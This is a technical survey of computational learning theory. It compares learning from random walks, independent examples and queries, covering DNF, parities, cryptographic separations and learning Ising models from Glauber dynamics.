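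For n = 1,000 and s = 1,024, this is a walk of about 4,270 steps, of which about 43 flip any of the ten relevant bits. The same number of independent strings would show the learner about 98% of the 1,024 settings of those bits. On these targets, then, the walk has the usual disadvantage of correlated examples, because the relevant bits seldom change. Learners with membership queries can succeed with a number of queries polynomial in s and log n, since they can set the relevant bits as they like once they have found them.

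### Pairs of noisy copies

The algorithm uses only pairs of strings and ignores the path between them. Bshouty and colleagues therefore defined a weaker model, the noise sensitivity model. Each example consists of a uniformly random string x, a string y that differs from x in each bit independently with probability (1 − ρ)/2, and the labels of both. The pairs are independent of one another. When ρ = 0, x and y are independent, and when ρ = 1, they are equal. Both cases are equivalent to ordinary learning from uniform examples.

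They proved that DNF is learnable in polynomial time in this model for every constant ρ strictly between 0 and 1. The pairs with a Poisson number of steps between them have exactly this distribution, since each bit flips an odd number of times with probability (1 − ρ)/2, so the averages above work unchanged.

Bshouty and colleagues' own proof takes another route. It describes y as a copy of x in which each bit has received a fresh random value with probability 1 − ρ, and keeps only the pairs in which all the bits of a set J are fresh. Over these pairs, f(x)f(y) has an average, T′(J), equal to the sum of ρ^|S| f̂(S)² over the sets S that have no position in J. The learner then gets T(I) by inclusion and exclusion, for example

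T({1, 2}) = T′(∅) − T′({1}) − T′({2}) + T′({1, 2}).

For the parity of bits 1 and 2 with ρ = 1/2, the first term is 1/4 and the others are 0, which gives the right value.

In this model, DNF formulas can be learned from pairs of strings that need not be neighbours. With ρ = 1/2, two 1,000-bit strings in a pair differ in about 250 positions, compared with 500 for independent strings. Bshouty and colleagues add that seeing the walk once every Cn steps is enough, for a constant C. But the learner cannot use examples spaced so far apart that they are nearly independent. On the 20-bit updating walk, a bit's values 152 steps apart have a correlation of only 0.0004, which leaves too little of the sum T(∅) for the learner to use.

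### Why the method fails on long parities

The weight ρ^|S| makes long parities very hard to detect. If the target is the parity of all 100 bits of a string and ρ = 1/2, then every T(I) equals 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the learner would need around 2²⁰⁰ pairs to distinguish that value from 0.

Choosing ρ close to 1 does not solve the problem. With ρ = 0.99, ρ¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so T(∅) is easy to estimate. But the learner's average for a set I is (1/ρ − 1)^|I| T(I), and the coefficient of T(I) shrinks by a factor of about 100 with each position in I. Each added position therefore multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 10,000, so the search cannot get far beyond the first few layers.

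A single long parity is still easy to learn from label changes, even with noise. Rules that combine many long parities, such as a weighted majority vote of them (a threshold of parities), are harder. This class includes all DNF formulas, since an s-term formula is a threshold of parities with total weight of order ns². Jackson's algorithm learns polynomial-weight thresholds of parities from membership queries, but the random-walk method takes exponential time on them. Bshouty and colleagues left open whether these thresholds can be learned efficiently from a random walk. Jackson and Wimmer partly answered this question in *New Results for Random Walk Learning* (2014) with a quasi-efficient algorithm that finds parities in a different way.

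## Comparing random walks with independent examples and with queries, 2003 to 2026

DNF formulas and noisy parities are easy to learn from a random walk. Nobody knows a comparably fast algorithm that uses independent examples, but one may exist. Elbaz and colleagues mention a $1,000 prize for finding such an algorithm for DNF under the uniform distribution. Proving that the walk is more powerful requires a class of functions that no fast algorithm can learn from independent examples.

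When error is measured under the uniform distribution, a learner on the walk can use thinning to run any algorithm for independent examples, with a slowdown of order n log n. A learner with membership queries can produce its own walk by flipping random bits and asking for the label of each new string. Queries are therefore at least as powerful as the walk, which is at least as powerful as independent examples.

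Proving that either step is strict requires an unproved assumption about computation. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find a small circuit that fits any sample, and all polynomial-size circuits would be learnable in all three models. Elbaz and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-time algorithm can invert on more than a negligible share of their outputs.

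Johan Håstad and colleagues had proved that pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do. A pseudorandom family contains one function f_s for each k-bit key s. Anyone with the key can compute f_s quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish f_s from a function whose values are independent coin tosses, even if it can query the function at inputs of its choice. Such functions cannot be learned efficiently from independent examples, random walks or queries. Altering them so that learners can recover the key in one model but not in another separates the models.

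### A key that leaks between neighbouring strings

Elbaz and colleagues first consider inputs with three parts: a k-bit string x, a number i from 1 to k written in binary, and a single bit b. The label is f_s(x) when b = 0 and f_s(x) XOR s[i] when b = 1, where s[i] is the ith bit of the key s. When the walk flips b, the label changes exactly when s[i] = 1, so a learner on the walk can learn the key one bit at a time. Independent examples almost never include two strings that differ only in b.

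This class probably separates the models, but a proof is hard to find. The labels depend on the key in two ways, through f_s and directly through s[i], and pseudorandomness protects a key only if nothing else reveals information about it. Elbaz and colleagues therefore use two keys, r and s, and one more input bit y:

| y | b | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | f_s(x) |
| 0 | 1 | f_s(x) XOR r[i] |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | f_r(x) |

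The function leaks r but never s, and the values of f_s hide the leak from anyone who does not see b flip.

When y = 0 and the walk flips b, the learner finds r[i]. The walk also changes the bits of i, so the learner eventually collects all of r and can compute the label of every input with y = 1. On inputs with y = 0, it still lacks s and guesses at random. Its error is 0 on one half of the inputs and 1/2 on the other, or 1/4 overall.

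With k = 128, the input has n = 137 bits. The updating walk flips b while y = 0 about once in 548 steps. To keep the analysis simple, Elbaz and colleagues use only pairs of consecutive strings, with the pairs spaced far enough apart on the walk to be independent. A given bit of r appears in such a pair with probability 1/(4kn), or 1 in 70,144. For δ = 0.01, about 712,000 pairs are enough. At one pair about every 3,250 steps, that takes 2.3 billion steps. In general, the bound on the number of steps grows like n²k log²(n/δ).

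### The hybrid argument

For independent examples, Elbaz and colleagues use a hybrid argument. They replace the parts of the function with truly random ones, one at a time, and show that a polynomial-time learner cannot detect any of the replacements.

The proof first replaces f_s with a random function F. Suppose some algorithm could detect the change. An attacker trying to tell whether an unknown function is f_s or random could then pick a key r, draw x, i, b and y at random, obtain the unknown function's value at x, and compute the label from the table. The attacker can do this without knowing s because s appears only inside f_s. The resulting examples have exactly the original distribution if the unknown function is f_s, and exactly the altered one if it is random, so the algorithm would break the pseudorandom family.

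The proof next removes r[i] from the labels. F(x) is a new coin toss for every new x, and XORing it with a fixed bit still gives a coin toss, so an algorithm can notice the removal only if it receives the same x twice. A million independent examples contain about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and each pair agrees on all 128 bits of x with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the chance of a repeat is about 10⁻²⁷. On the updating walk, consecutive strings have the same x about half the time, so this step of the proof fails.

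Once the leak is gone, r appears only inside f_r, so the argument that removed f_s also removes f_r. Every label is then a random bit. A polynomial-time learner with independent examples therefore cannot distinguish the original function from random labels. Its error cannot be noticeably below 1/2, because testing its prediction on a new example would then distinguish the two. With random-walk examples, the error is 1/4.

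### From accuracy 3/4 to any accuracy

The learner on the walk cannot get its error below 1/4 because nothing reveals s. Giving the inputs with y = 0 a smaller share would produce a different class for each ε, but PAC learning requires a single class that is learnable to every accuracy. Elbaz and colleagues solve this by chaining many copies of the function together.

The new class uses k keys, r₁ to r_k, and adds k − 1 input bits, z. The position j of the first 1 in z determines which copy of the two-key function gives the label. Copy j leaks r_j and uses r_{j+1} to hide the leak, and the next copy leaks r_{j+1}. Half of all inputs use the first copy, a quarter use the second, and so on.

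Once the learner has the first v keys, it knows every label in copies 1 to v − 1 and half of the labels in copy v, and it guesses the rest. Its error is

3 / 2^(v+2),

which is 4.7% for four keys and 0.6% for seven. Reaching a smaller error means waiting for rarer copies. Copy j covers a 2^(−j) share of the inputs, so the waiting time grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the total time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

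With independent examples, the chain is as hard to learn as the single copy. The function never leaks the last key, so one can replace that key's pseudorandom function with a random one. This hides the leaks of the previous key, so one can replace that key's pseudorandom function too, and the argument continues back to r₁. Each of the k rounds adds only a negligible chance of detection.

The gap between the models is entirely computational. The class has one function for each choice of k keys of k bits, or 2^(k²) functions, so its VC dimension is at most k². For k = 128, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 227,000 independent examples are enough by the bound for finite classes, and any set of keys that fits them all gives an accurate rule. Finding such keys is hard because there are 2^16,384 possible choices. A learner with unlimited time would do better with independent examples, because a random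 walk takes far longer to provide the same information.

### Queries are stronger than the walk

Bshouty and colleagues had already shown in 2003 that queries are more powerful than the random walk if one-way functions exist. They take a pseudorandom function f_s on n-bit strings, with an n-bit key s, and change its value only at the n strings with exactly one bit set, so that the string with bit i set has the label s[i].

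A learner with queries asks for the labels of these n strings, which give it the whole key and therefore the exact function. Every string on a random walk is uniformly distributed, so for n = 128 a walk of a billion steps hits one of the special strings with probability below 10⁻²⁷. If the walk misses them all, every label comes from f_s. A learner with queries can generate such a walk itself, so an algorithm that could learn from the walk could also learn f_s from queries, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out.

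Both classes are artificial. The proofs show that the models differ, but not whether they differ on DNF formulas or any other class that people had wanted to learn. For those classes, the comparison depends on known algorithms.

### Thresholds of parities

The random-walk algorithm for DNF fails on long parities, and therefore on thresholds of parities, which are weighted majority votes of parity functions. *On Learning Thresholds of Parities and Unions of Rectangles in Random Walk Models* (Roch 2018, dating from 2007) shows that a slightly different walk removes this difficulty. The cyclic walk replaces one bit per step with a fresh random bit, going through the positions in a fixed order instead of picking them at random.

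The query-based search of Kushilevitz and Mansour needs pairs of strings that agree on the last n − k positions and are independent on the first k. The learner averages the product of the two labels, multiplied by the product of a parity's values on the two k-bit parts. This average equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients in one branch of the search. If the cyclic walk updates the last positions first, it produces such a pair every 2n steps, so polynomial-weight thresholds of parities are learnable from it in polynomial time. On the ordinary walk with n = 100 and k = 10, the next ten steps update exactly the ten required positions about once in 28 trillion attempts. By the argument with the special strings, the cyclic walk is also weaker than queries if one-way functions exist.

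Roch also proved a negative result about learning from pairs of noisy copies with statistical queries. Instead of seeing individual examples, the learner names a function of an example and its label, or here of a pair of strings and their two labels, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance τ. The DNF algorithm of Bshouty and colleagues uses only queries of this kind. Statistical queries cannot find parities efficiently if the chance of updating each bit is much larger than (log n)/n. For n = 100 and a chance of 1/2, any one query has an average squared correlation of at most 0.625¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻²¹, over all parities, so at a tolerance of 0.001 a learner would need on the order of 10¹⁴ queries. The result needs no cryptographic assumption. When the chance is of order (log n)/n or less, a noticeable share of the pairs differ in a single bit, and parities become easy to learn.

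Jackson and Wimmer found an algorithm for the ordinary walk that learns a threshold of parities of total weight w in time n^(O(log(w/ε))). It repeatedly estimates the same sum of squared coefficients, restricted to parities that include or exclude chosen positions. Each estimate takes about n^k steps of the walk when there are k chosen positions, so the algorithm has to keep k small.

The learner first tests each position separately. For position i, the squared coefficients of the parities that contain i add up to the probability that flipping bit i changes the label. The learner is looking for a parity whose coefficient is at least θ in absolute value. If the sum for the parities that contain i is below θ², that parity does not contain i, and if the sum for the parities without i is below θ², it does. When the examples have 100 bits and the target is itself a parity, one of the two sums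 is zero for every position, so 100 such tests are enough.

If both sides are above θ², the algorithm searches the lighter side first. It either finds a suitable parity there or rules that side out, which also settles position i. Each move to the lighter side at least halves the weight, apart from small estimation errors. Since the weight starts at 1 and must stay above θ², the search can fix at most 2 log₂(1/θ) positions at once. A threshold of parities with weight w always has a coefficient of at least 1/(2w + 1), so for w = 10 the recursion is at most eight levels deep.

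The same procedure learns parities agnostically in polynomial time for any constant ε, while the best algorithms for independent uniform examples take 2^(O(n/log n)).

### Other walks and other goals

Jackson and Wimmer also studied walks whose new bits come from a biased coin, so that the stationary distribution is a product distribution instead of the uniform one. DNF formulas are still learnable in polynomial time from these walks, and juntas, which are functions that depend on only k of the n bits, are agnostically learnable in polynomial time. The result for thresholds of parities does not carry over, because Fourier methods cannot learn them efficiently from a biased walk. Roch had earlier extended the DNF result to strings whose positions take b values instead of two. The counterpart of a DNF formula is then a union of rectangles, each of which restricts every position to a range of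 values.

Arpe and Mossel (2008), in *Agnostically Learning Juntas from Random Walks*, had treated the uniform case for juntas, with a running time polynomial in n, 2^(k²), ε^(−k) and log(1/δ). They focused on noise. Random errors in the labels do little harm on a walk, and they showed that the learner can also handle labels that don't follow any junta.

In exact learning, the learner must find the target with no error. *On Exact Learning from Random Walk* (Bshouty and Bentov, 2006) replaced the usual teacher, who may choose any examples, with one whose examples follow a random walk. It gave both positive and negative results on whether this restriction makes learning easier. Bentov's master's thesis at the Technion, *Exact Learning from Random Walk* (2009), continued the comparison of random-walk examples with adversarial and uniform ones for juntas on O(log n) bits, general DNF formulas,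 and read-once DNF formulas, in which each variable appears only once.

In all these models except the adversarial one, the bits are independent under the distribution that defines the error. Kanade and Mossel drop this condition and let the stationary distribution be a Markov random field, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours in a graph. One example is the Ising model, where every node has the value +1 or −1 and neighbours tend to agree. The chain picks a random node and does nothing with probability 1/2. Otherwise it flips the node with a probability that depends on the neighbours. On a ring with interaction strength 0.2, this probability is 0.31 if the node agrees with both neighbours and 0.69 if it disagrees with both. The chain mixes rapidly if the interactions are weak enough.

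Kanade and Mossel's learner finds juntas in polynomial time from a labelled path of the Markov chain, under technical conditions on the chain. At most one node changes per step, so a change of label still shows that the label depends on that node. Their other results replace parities with eigenvectors of the chain's transition matrix, which are orthogonal under the stationary distribution just as parities are under the uniform distribution. The learners in these results need only independent labelled examples and the ability to run the chain without labels. Of these results, only the one for juntas uses correlation between labelled examples.

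The algorithms described so far were designed for the random walk, and *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) asked whether an ordinary neural network can benefit from it too. On independent uniform examples, gradient methods of limited precision need n^(Ω(k)) steps to learn a parity of k out of n bits. Cornacchia and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a lazy walk, using a first-phase loss that compared the change in the label from one step to the next with the change in the network's output. For a parity, the product of the change in the label and the change in bit j averages to zero whether or not bit j matters. The square of this product has a positive average if bit j matters and is zero if it does not, and the gradient reflects this difference. After the first phase, the weights are concentrated on the relevant bits, and a second phase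 fits the function.

For fixed k and fixed accuracy, the number of steps is linear in n up to logarithmic factors, provided every relevant bit changes the label often enough. The loss and batch size also matter. With large batches and a standard convex loss that scores each example separately, such as squared error, noisy gradient descent provably faces nearly the same barrier on the walk as on independent examples.

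### Where independent examples stood in late 2026

The table compares running times when error is measured under the uniform distribution. The first three rows give the best known algorithms, and the last two give theorems that hold if one-way functions exist.

| Class | Independent examples | Random walk | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of polynomial size | n^(O(log(n/ε))) | polynomial | polynomial |
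| Juntas on k bits | about n^(0.6k) | polynomial in n and 2^k | polynomial in n and 2^k |
| Parities, arbitrary labels | 2^(O(n/log n)) | n^(O(log(1/ε))) | polynomial |
| Chain of leaking keys | not polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Key stored at n special strings | not polynomial | not polynomial | polynomial |

Turning the first three rows into theorems would require proving that independent uniform examples are not enough. Two papers from November 2026 prove hardness for closely related problems.

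Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, works in the distribution-free model. Learning with errors (LWE) resembles noisy parity with larger numbers. A secret vector s has n entries modulo q, and each sample consists of a random vector a and the inner product of a and s plus a small random error. The task is to distinguish such samples from uniformly random ones. If no algorithm can do this in time 2^(o(n)), Vardi proves, then no learner can handle juntas on log N of N variables in time

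N^(o(log N / (log log N)²)).

Brute force takes N^(O(log N)) time, which is close to the lower bound. Even juntas on slightly more than log log N · log log log N variables are not learnable in polynomial time. The bounds for juntas on k variables also hold for decision trees with at most 2^k leaves. The learner may output any rule.

The proof turns a learner into an attack on an encryption scheme by Oded Regev. Anyone can encrypt a bit with the public key, so an attacker can produce any number of labelled examples, each consisting of a ciphertext and the bit it encrypts. The target function is decryption with the secret key. Ordinary decryption depends on the whole ciphertext, so Vardi enlarges the input. He splits the secret into blocks and, for each block, lists the contribution that every possible value of the block would make to the inner product. The true secret determines which entry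 to read from each list, and its position is the same for every ciphertext. Decryption reads only those few entries, so it is a junta on a very long input. A learner that predicted the bits would work on a genuine public key and fail on a random one, and distinguishing the two would solve LWE.

The examples in this proof are far from uniform. All the lists come from one ciphertext, so flipping a single bit of an example nearly always gives a string that no ciphertext produces. Vardi leaves the uniform distribution as an open question, so the table's second row still compares known algorithms. Independent sampling counts as a rapidly mixing Markov chain, so a polynomial-time junta learner that worked on every such chain would contradict his theorem. The random walk's advantage for juntas therefore depends on its particular transitions.

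For DNF formulas under arbitrary distributions, the best known running time is 2^(O(n^(1/3))), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) notes that nobody has improved this bound in over two decades. Every junta on k variables has a DNF formula with at most 2^k terms, so Vardi's hardness result also applies to polynomial-size DNF.

Two results from the autumn of 2026 come close to refuting Vardi's assumption. In one of them, *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*, Lin and Vasudevan (2026) solve LWE in time 2^(O(n/log log n)), which is 2^(o(n)), but their errors are smaller than any fixed power of n, while Vardi's are of size about √n. Vardi also proves polynomial-time hardness, for somewhat larger juntas, from a weaker assumption that rules out only algorithms with running time 2^(O(n^β)) for some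 fixed β between 1/2 and 1. An algorithm as slow as Lin and Vasudevan's would not refute the weaker assumption, whatever the size of the errors.

The other result is a quantum algorithm found by an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model. KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, reports that it solves variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time by exploiting their extra algebraic structure. Vardi's assumptions concern ordinary computers and plain LWE, which lacks that structure. He points out that they would follow if certain problems on general lattices were hard even for quantum computers, and an attack on structured lattices does not affect this argument either. According to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, three companion papers support the security of lattice-based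 encryption. The existence of one-way functions is a much weaker assumption. It requires only one function that is hard to invert, so the failure of one candidate would not disprove it.

Foroughmand-Araabi, Goliaei and Golla (2026), in *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution*, prove an unconditional lower bound under the uniform distribution for learners restricted to statistical queries about single examples. The targets are monotone DNF formulas, which contain no negated variables. The hard cases have only n^(o(1)) terms, yet a learner that makes Q queries with tolerance τ and reaches an error of 1/100 must have Q/τ² larger than any polynomial in n. In the proof, the target is an OR of rare events on blocks of variables, with the variables shuffled at random. Any single query has nearly the same answer for almost every shuffle, so the answers hardly help the learner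 identify the target.

This was already known for unrestricted DNF, because a parity of about log s bits has a DNF formula with s terms. The new theorem extends it to monotone formulas. The algorithm of Bshouty and colleagues learns all polynomial-size DNF formulas, including monotone ones, from averages over pairs of strings from the walk. So among learners that use only averages, pairs from the walk are provably more powerful than single independent examples.

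A learner that sees individual labelled examples can do more than take averages. For instance, Gaussian elimination finds a parity from slightly more than n noise-free examples, although no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn parities. Foroughmand-Araabi and colleagues state that their theorem does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for learning monotone DNF from ordinary labelled examples. The best known algorithms for that problem take quasi-polynomial time.

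## Learning a distribution from the path of its Markov chain, 2014 to 2026

A learner on a random walk over bit strings knows how the walk moves and receives a label with every string. People who study neurons or social networks usually have neither the rule of movement nor the labels. They record how a system changes over time and want to find out which of its parts influence each other. In the mathematical version of this problem, the learner sees a single path of a Markov chain on n variables and has to recover the chain's unknown stationary distribution. Kanade and Mossel used chains of this kind, but their learner could run the chain itself and was trying to learn a function of its state.

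### Markov random fields and Glauber dynamics

In the Ising model, each of n variables, or spins, has the value +1 or −1. A string x has a probability proportional to

exp(Σ θ_ij x_i x_j),

where the sum runs over the edges {i, j} of a graph. A positive coupling θ_ij makes spins i and j more likely to agree. A Markov random field of order k allows interactions among up to k variables at once. Its exponent is a polynomial ψ(x) whose terms are products of at most k different variables, such as 0.8x₁x₂x₃. Two variables are neighbours if they appear together in some term. Given the values of its neighbours, a variable is independent of all the others. A learner usually looks for the graph of neighbours first and then for the coefficients, which together determine the distribution.

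Glauber dynamics is a Markov chain with this stationary distribution. At each step it picks a variable at random and redraws it from its conditional distribution given the current values of all the others. In the Ising model, the new value of spin i is +1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2 Σ θ_ij x_j)),

where the sum runs over the neighbours of i. If all the couplings are zero, this probability is always 1/2 and the chain is the updating walk.

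For two spins with coupling 0.5, strings in which the spins agree have weight e^0.5, or 1.65, and the others have weight e^(−0.5), or 0.61. A redrawn spin therefore agrees with its neighbour with probability 1.65/(1.65 + 0.61), or 0.73, whatever happened before. Because agreement after each update is independent of earlier updates and has the same probability, m updates give the learner as much information about the coupling as m independent samples. This holds even when the chain mixes slowly. With coupling 3, the relaxation time is 404 updates, compared with 3.7 for coupling 0.5, and the spins stay mostly +1 or mostly −1 for hundreds of updates at a time. The learner does not need to wait for them to change, because every update is a draw from the conditional distribution.

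Independent samples may be unrealistic for larger models. On some graphs, every chain that changes one variable at a time takes exponentially long to approach its stationary distribution, and sampling from some of these models is computationally intractable unless NP = RP. In *Learning graphical models from the Glauber dynamics* (2014), Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah remark that it is hard to imagine nature producing independent samples from such models, while a path of Glauber dynamics avoids this problem. In *Exponential Reduction in Sample Complexity with Learning of Ising Model Dynamics* (2021), Arkopal Dutt and colleagues give the spike trains of biological neural networks as an example of data from a system out of equilibrium.

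### A noisy parity inside a Markov random field

A learner may be unable to learn quickly even from independent samples. Suppose the polynomial ψ has a single term, 1.1 times the product of the variables in an unknown set S of size k. That product is then +1 with probability 0.9, while any k − 1 variables are independent fair coin tosses. Each variable in S is therefore the parity of the others in S with noise rate 0.1.

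Finding S is a noisy parity problem, which is easy with labels from a random walk. About k log(n/k) independent samples also contain enough information to find S, but the best known running time from such samples is n^(ck), with c between 1/2 and 1, according to *Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2024). All earlier algorithms for learning fields of order k from independent samples take time n^(Θ(k)), and most researchers believe that an exponent proportional to k is unavoidable. With 1,000 variables and k = 6, S could be any of about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ sets.

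On a path of Glauber dynamics, the learner can test two variables at a time. If i and j are both in S and x_j flips while the others stay the same, the probability that a redraw of x_i gives +1 changes from 0.9 to 0.1 or from 0.1 to 0.9. If j is not in S, the flip does not change this probability. There are 499,500 pairs to test, whatever k is. The test is harder than with labels from a random walk, where the label changes as soon as a relevant bit flips, because the flip of x_j affects x_i only when the chain next redraws x_i, and the learner then sees a single noisy draw.

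### Testing pairs in short windows

The cleanest evidence about a pair would be an update of i, then one of j, then another of i, with nothing in between. With 1,000 variables, a given sequence of three updates occurs only about once in a billion steps. Bresler and colleagues use the fact that other variables may change freely as long as they are not neighbours of i. They measure time so that each variable updates once per unit on average, and they cut the path into windows of a short length L. For each pair, their algorithm does the following:

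1. It selects the windows in which i but not j updates in the first third, j but not i in the second, and i but not j in the last.
2. From these it keeps the windows in which x_j has changed between the end of the first third and the end of the second.
3. In each window it has kept, it subtracts the value of x_i that goes with x_j = −1 from the value that goes with x_j = +1.
4. It averages these differences over all windows, counting the discarded ones as zero, and adds the edge {i, j} if the average is far enough from zero.

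If i and j are not neighbours, the average differs from zero only by chance or because another neighbour of i updated during the window. A small enough L keeps the second effect below the threshold. If i and j are neighbours in an Ising model, the coupling always pushes x_i in the same direction relative to x_j, so the windows' contributions add up.

Suppose that every coupling is between α and β in absolute value and no variable has more than d neighbours. Bresler and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds the whole graph with probability at least 1 − 1/n if the path lasts

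(10⁶ e^(20dβ) / α²) log n

units of time. The total number of updates is n times this, and the running time is of order n² log n for fixed d, α and β. The path can start from any state and the chain need not mix. Whatever the state at the start of a window, the expected difference has the same lower bound for neighbours and the same upper bound for other pairs, so a concentration inequality for sums of dependent variables applies.

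The constants are enormous. With three neighbours per variable and every coupling equal to 0.5, the theorem requires about 4 × 10¹⁹ × ln n updates per variable. Bresler and colleagues also proved that any learner needs at least e^(2βd/3) log n/(32e⁶α) units of time, so the factor log n and some exponential dependence on dβ are unavoidable. For example, a spin whose ten neighbours are all +1, each with coupling 0.5, takes the value +1 with probability 0.99995. If one neighbour flips, the probability only falls to 0.9997, so the learner needs thousands of redraws to notice the difference.

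In 2014, nearly all fast algorithms for independent samples required the correlation between distant variables to decay, but Bresler's algorithm for learning from the chain's path did not. A year later he found an efficient algorithm for independent samples that also worked without this condition. For Ising models, algorithms for the two kinds of data now have similar running times.

Gaitonde and colleagues point out a flaw in the published analysis. Keeping only the windows in which x_j flips also changes the distribution of the earlier value of x_i, since x_i influenced the flip. In the example of the two spins with coupling 0.5, if x_j starts at +1, a redraw makes x_i equal to +1 with probability 0.73. Then x_j flips to −1 with probability 0.27 if x_i is +1, and with probability 0.73 if x_i is −1. Among the windows with a flip, x_i was therefore +1 before the flip only half the time. The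 average difference in these windows is 0.46, instead of the 0.92 expected if the flip were independent of x_i. The test still detects the edge in this example, and Gaitonde and colleagues say that a change to the algorithm and its analysis avoids the problem in general.

### Two draws before and two after

The test for Ising models fails for models with higher-order interactions because the influence of one variable on another can change direction. If the only interaction term is 1.1x₁x₂x₃, variables 1 and 2 tend to agree while x₃ is +1 and disagree while it is −1, so the two effects cancel over a long path.

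A cleverer use of one draw of x_i for each value of x_j would detect this particular interaction, since the two draws would usually disagree. But Gaitonde and colleagues proved that no test of this kind works for every field of order 3, even with unlimited data, in an idealized setting where each pair of draws comes with fresh values of the other variables from the stationary distribution. Their proof compares two fields on five variables:

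ψ₁ = βx₁x₃ + αx₁x₂x₄ + βx₂x₅ and ψ₂ = αx₁x₃ + αx₂x₃ + αx₄x₅.

Variables 1 and 2 are neighbours in the first field but not in the second. In ψ₁, the middle term makes the two draws of x₁ disagree more often, while a large β makes them agree more often because both tend to follow x₃. When α = 0.5, the two effects balance at β = 0.757. In both fields the draws then agree with probability 0.607 and have exactly the same joint distribution.

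Two draws for each value of x_j solve the problem. Let p be the probability that x_i is redrawn as +1 before j updates, and p′ the probability afterwards. The learner wants to know whether p and p′ ever differ, and (p − p′)² is positive whichever way the influence goes. Expanding the square gives p² − 2pp′ + p′². The product of two independent draws has an average of p², which a single draw cannot provide. Gaitonde and colleagues therefore wait for windows in which the updates of the pair follow the pattern i, i, j, i, i. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be 1 or 0 according to whether the first two redraws of x_i gave +1 or −1, and define Y₁′ and Y₂′ in the same way for the last two. The learner averages

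Z = Y₁Y₂ − 2Y₁Y₁′ + Y₁′Y₂′

over these windows and adds the edge if the average is above a threshold.

The middle term uses Y₁ instead of Y₂ to avoid the flaw in the earlier analysis. The update of j depends on Y₂, the current value of x_i, but not on Y₁, which the second redraw has already replaced. The learner also keeps windows in which x_j stays the same. If no other neighbour updates, the average of Z over all windows is the probability that x_j flips times the value of (p − p′)² after a flip.

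With the single term of strength 1.1, x_j flips in a window with probability 0.18, and then (p − p′)² is 0.8², or 0.64. The average of Z is therefore about 0.115 for two variables in S, if no other variable in S updates during the window, and 0 for any other pair. These numbers don't depend on the size of S. However, a larger S requires a shorter window, so that its other variables are likely to stay unchanged, and the pattern of five updates is rarer in a shorter window. Halving the window's length makes the pattern about 32 times less likely.

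For a general polynomial, the influence of j on i depends on the other neighbours and may be close to zero most of the time. Gaitonde and colleagues show that the dynamics keeps these neighbours random enough for the influence to be noticeable with a probability whose lower bound shrinks exponentially in k but does not depend on n. Their algorithm then learns the graph from O(n log n) updates in O(n² log n) time, with constants polynomial in d^k, e^(λk) and 1/α. Here λ bounds the total strength of the terms that contain any one variable, and α is a lower bound on the strength of the interactions. As in 2014, the path may start anywhere, the chain need not mix, and the learner sees every update, including those that leave a value unchanged.

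The bounds now depend on k through the constant instead of the exponent of n, but the constant is still very large. For a single term of strength 1 on six variables, the proof's settings require a path of more than 10⁸² units of time. Gaitonde and colleagues call their bounds pessimistic, and in their experiments the method succeeded with much less data. On noisy parities they compared it with Sparsitron, an algorithm by Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka for independent samples. They used a heuristic window length, counted a run as a success if it found roughly the right neighbours of one variable, and stopped each run after 1,500 seconds. The table gives the share of successful runs with 40 variables.

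| Variables in the parity | Path of Glauber dynamics | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The times exclude generating the data. The results support the predicted difference in computation, but with only 40 variables, they do not show how the method would perform on thousands.

### Coefficients and hidden variables

Once the learner has the graph, it can find the coefficients from labelled examples. Each time x_i is redrawn, the learner gets an example whose input is the current values of x_i's neighbours and whose label is the new value of x_i. It fits the coefficients by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. With 1,000 variables and k = 6, if x_i has five neighbours, at most 32 coefficients are relevant to it. Without the graph, the learner would have to consider about 8 × 10¹² products of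 five other variables.

The usual proof that logistic regression works relies on independent samples. In *A Unified Approach to Learning Ising Models* (2023), Gaitonde and Mossel replaced the step that needs independence with an inequality for dependent sequences. They showed that learning an Ising model from the path increases the number of samples needed by at most a factor polynomial in log log n. The 2024 paper extends the method to higher-order models. It uses only updates of x_i that are at least 4n ln d steps apart, so that the chain has probably redrawn all the neighbours of x_i between one update and the next.

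Paths can also contain information that independent samples lack. Suppose the only term is 1.1x₁x₂x₃ and the learner cannot observe x₃. In independent samples, x₁ and x₂ are two independent fair coin tosses, as they would be without any interaction, so no amount of data reveals that they are neighbours. On a path, x₃ keeps its value for a while, and during that time x₁ and x₂ tend to agree or disagree, depending on that value. The test with five updates uses only the updates of i and j, so it still recovers the graph among the observed variables. This advantage doesn't depend on a computational assumption, unlike the separations based on pseudorandom functions.

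### When the learner sees only changes

Both algorithms need to know when the chain redraws a variable and gets the same value again. An observer of a real system would rarely have this information. In a social network, for example, it would mean knowing that someone had reconsidered a purchase and decided against it. Bresler and colleagues had already noted that learning without it might be much harder. The learner would then see only the redraws that changed a value, which are a biased sample of all redraws.

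*Better Models and Algorithms for Learning Ising Models from Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2025) solves this problem for Ising models by comparing short sequences of flips that return both variables to their starting values. In the sequence i, i, j, j, variable i flips and flips back before j does the same. In j, i, i, j, variable i flips and flips back while x_j has its other value. If i and j are not neighbours, the two sequences are about equally likely within a very short interval.

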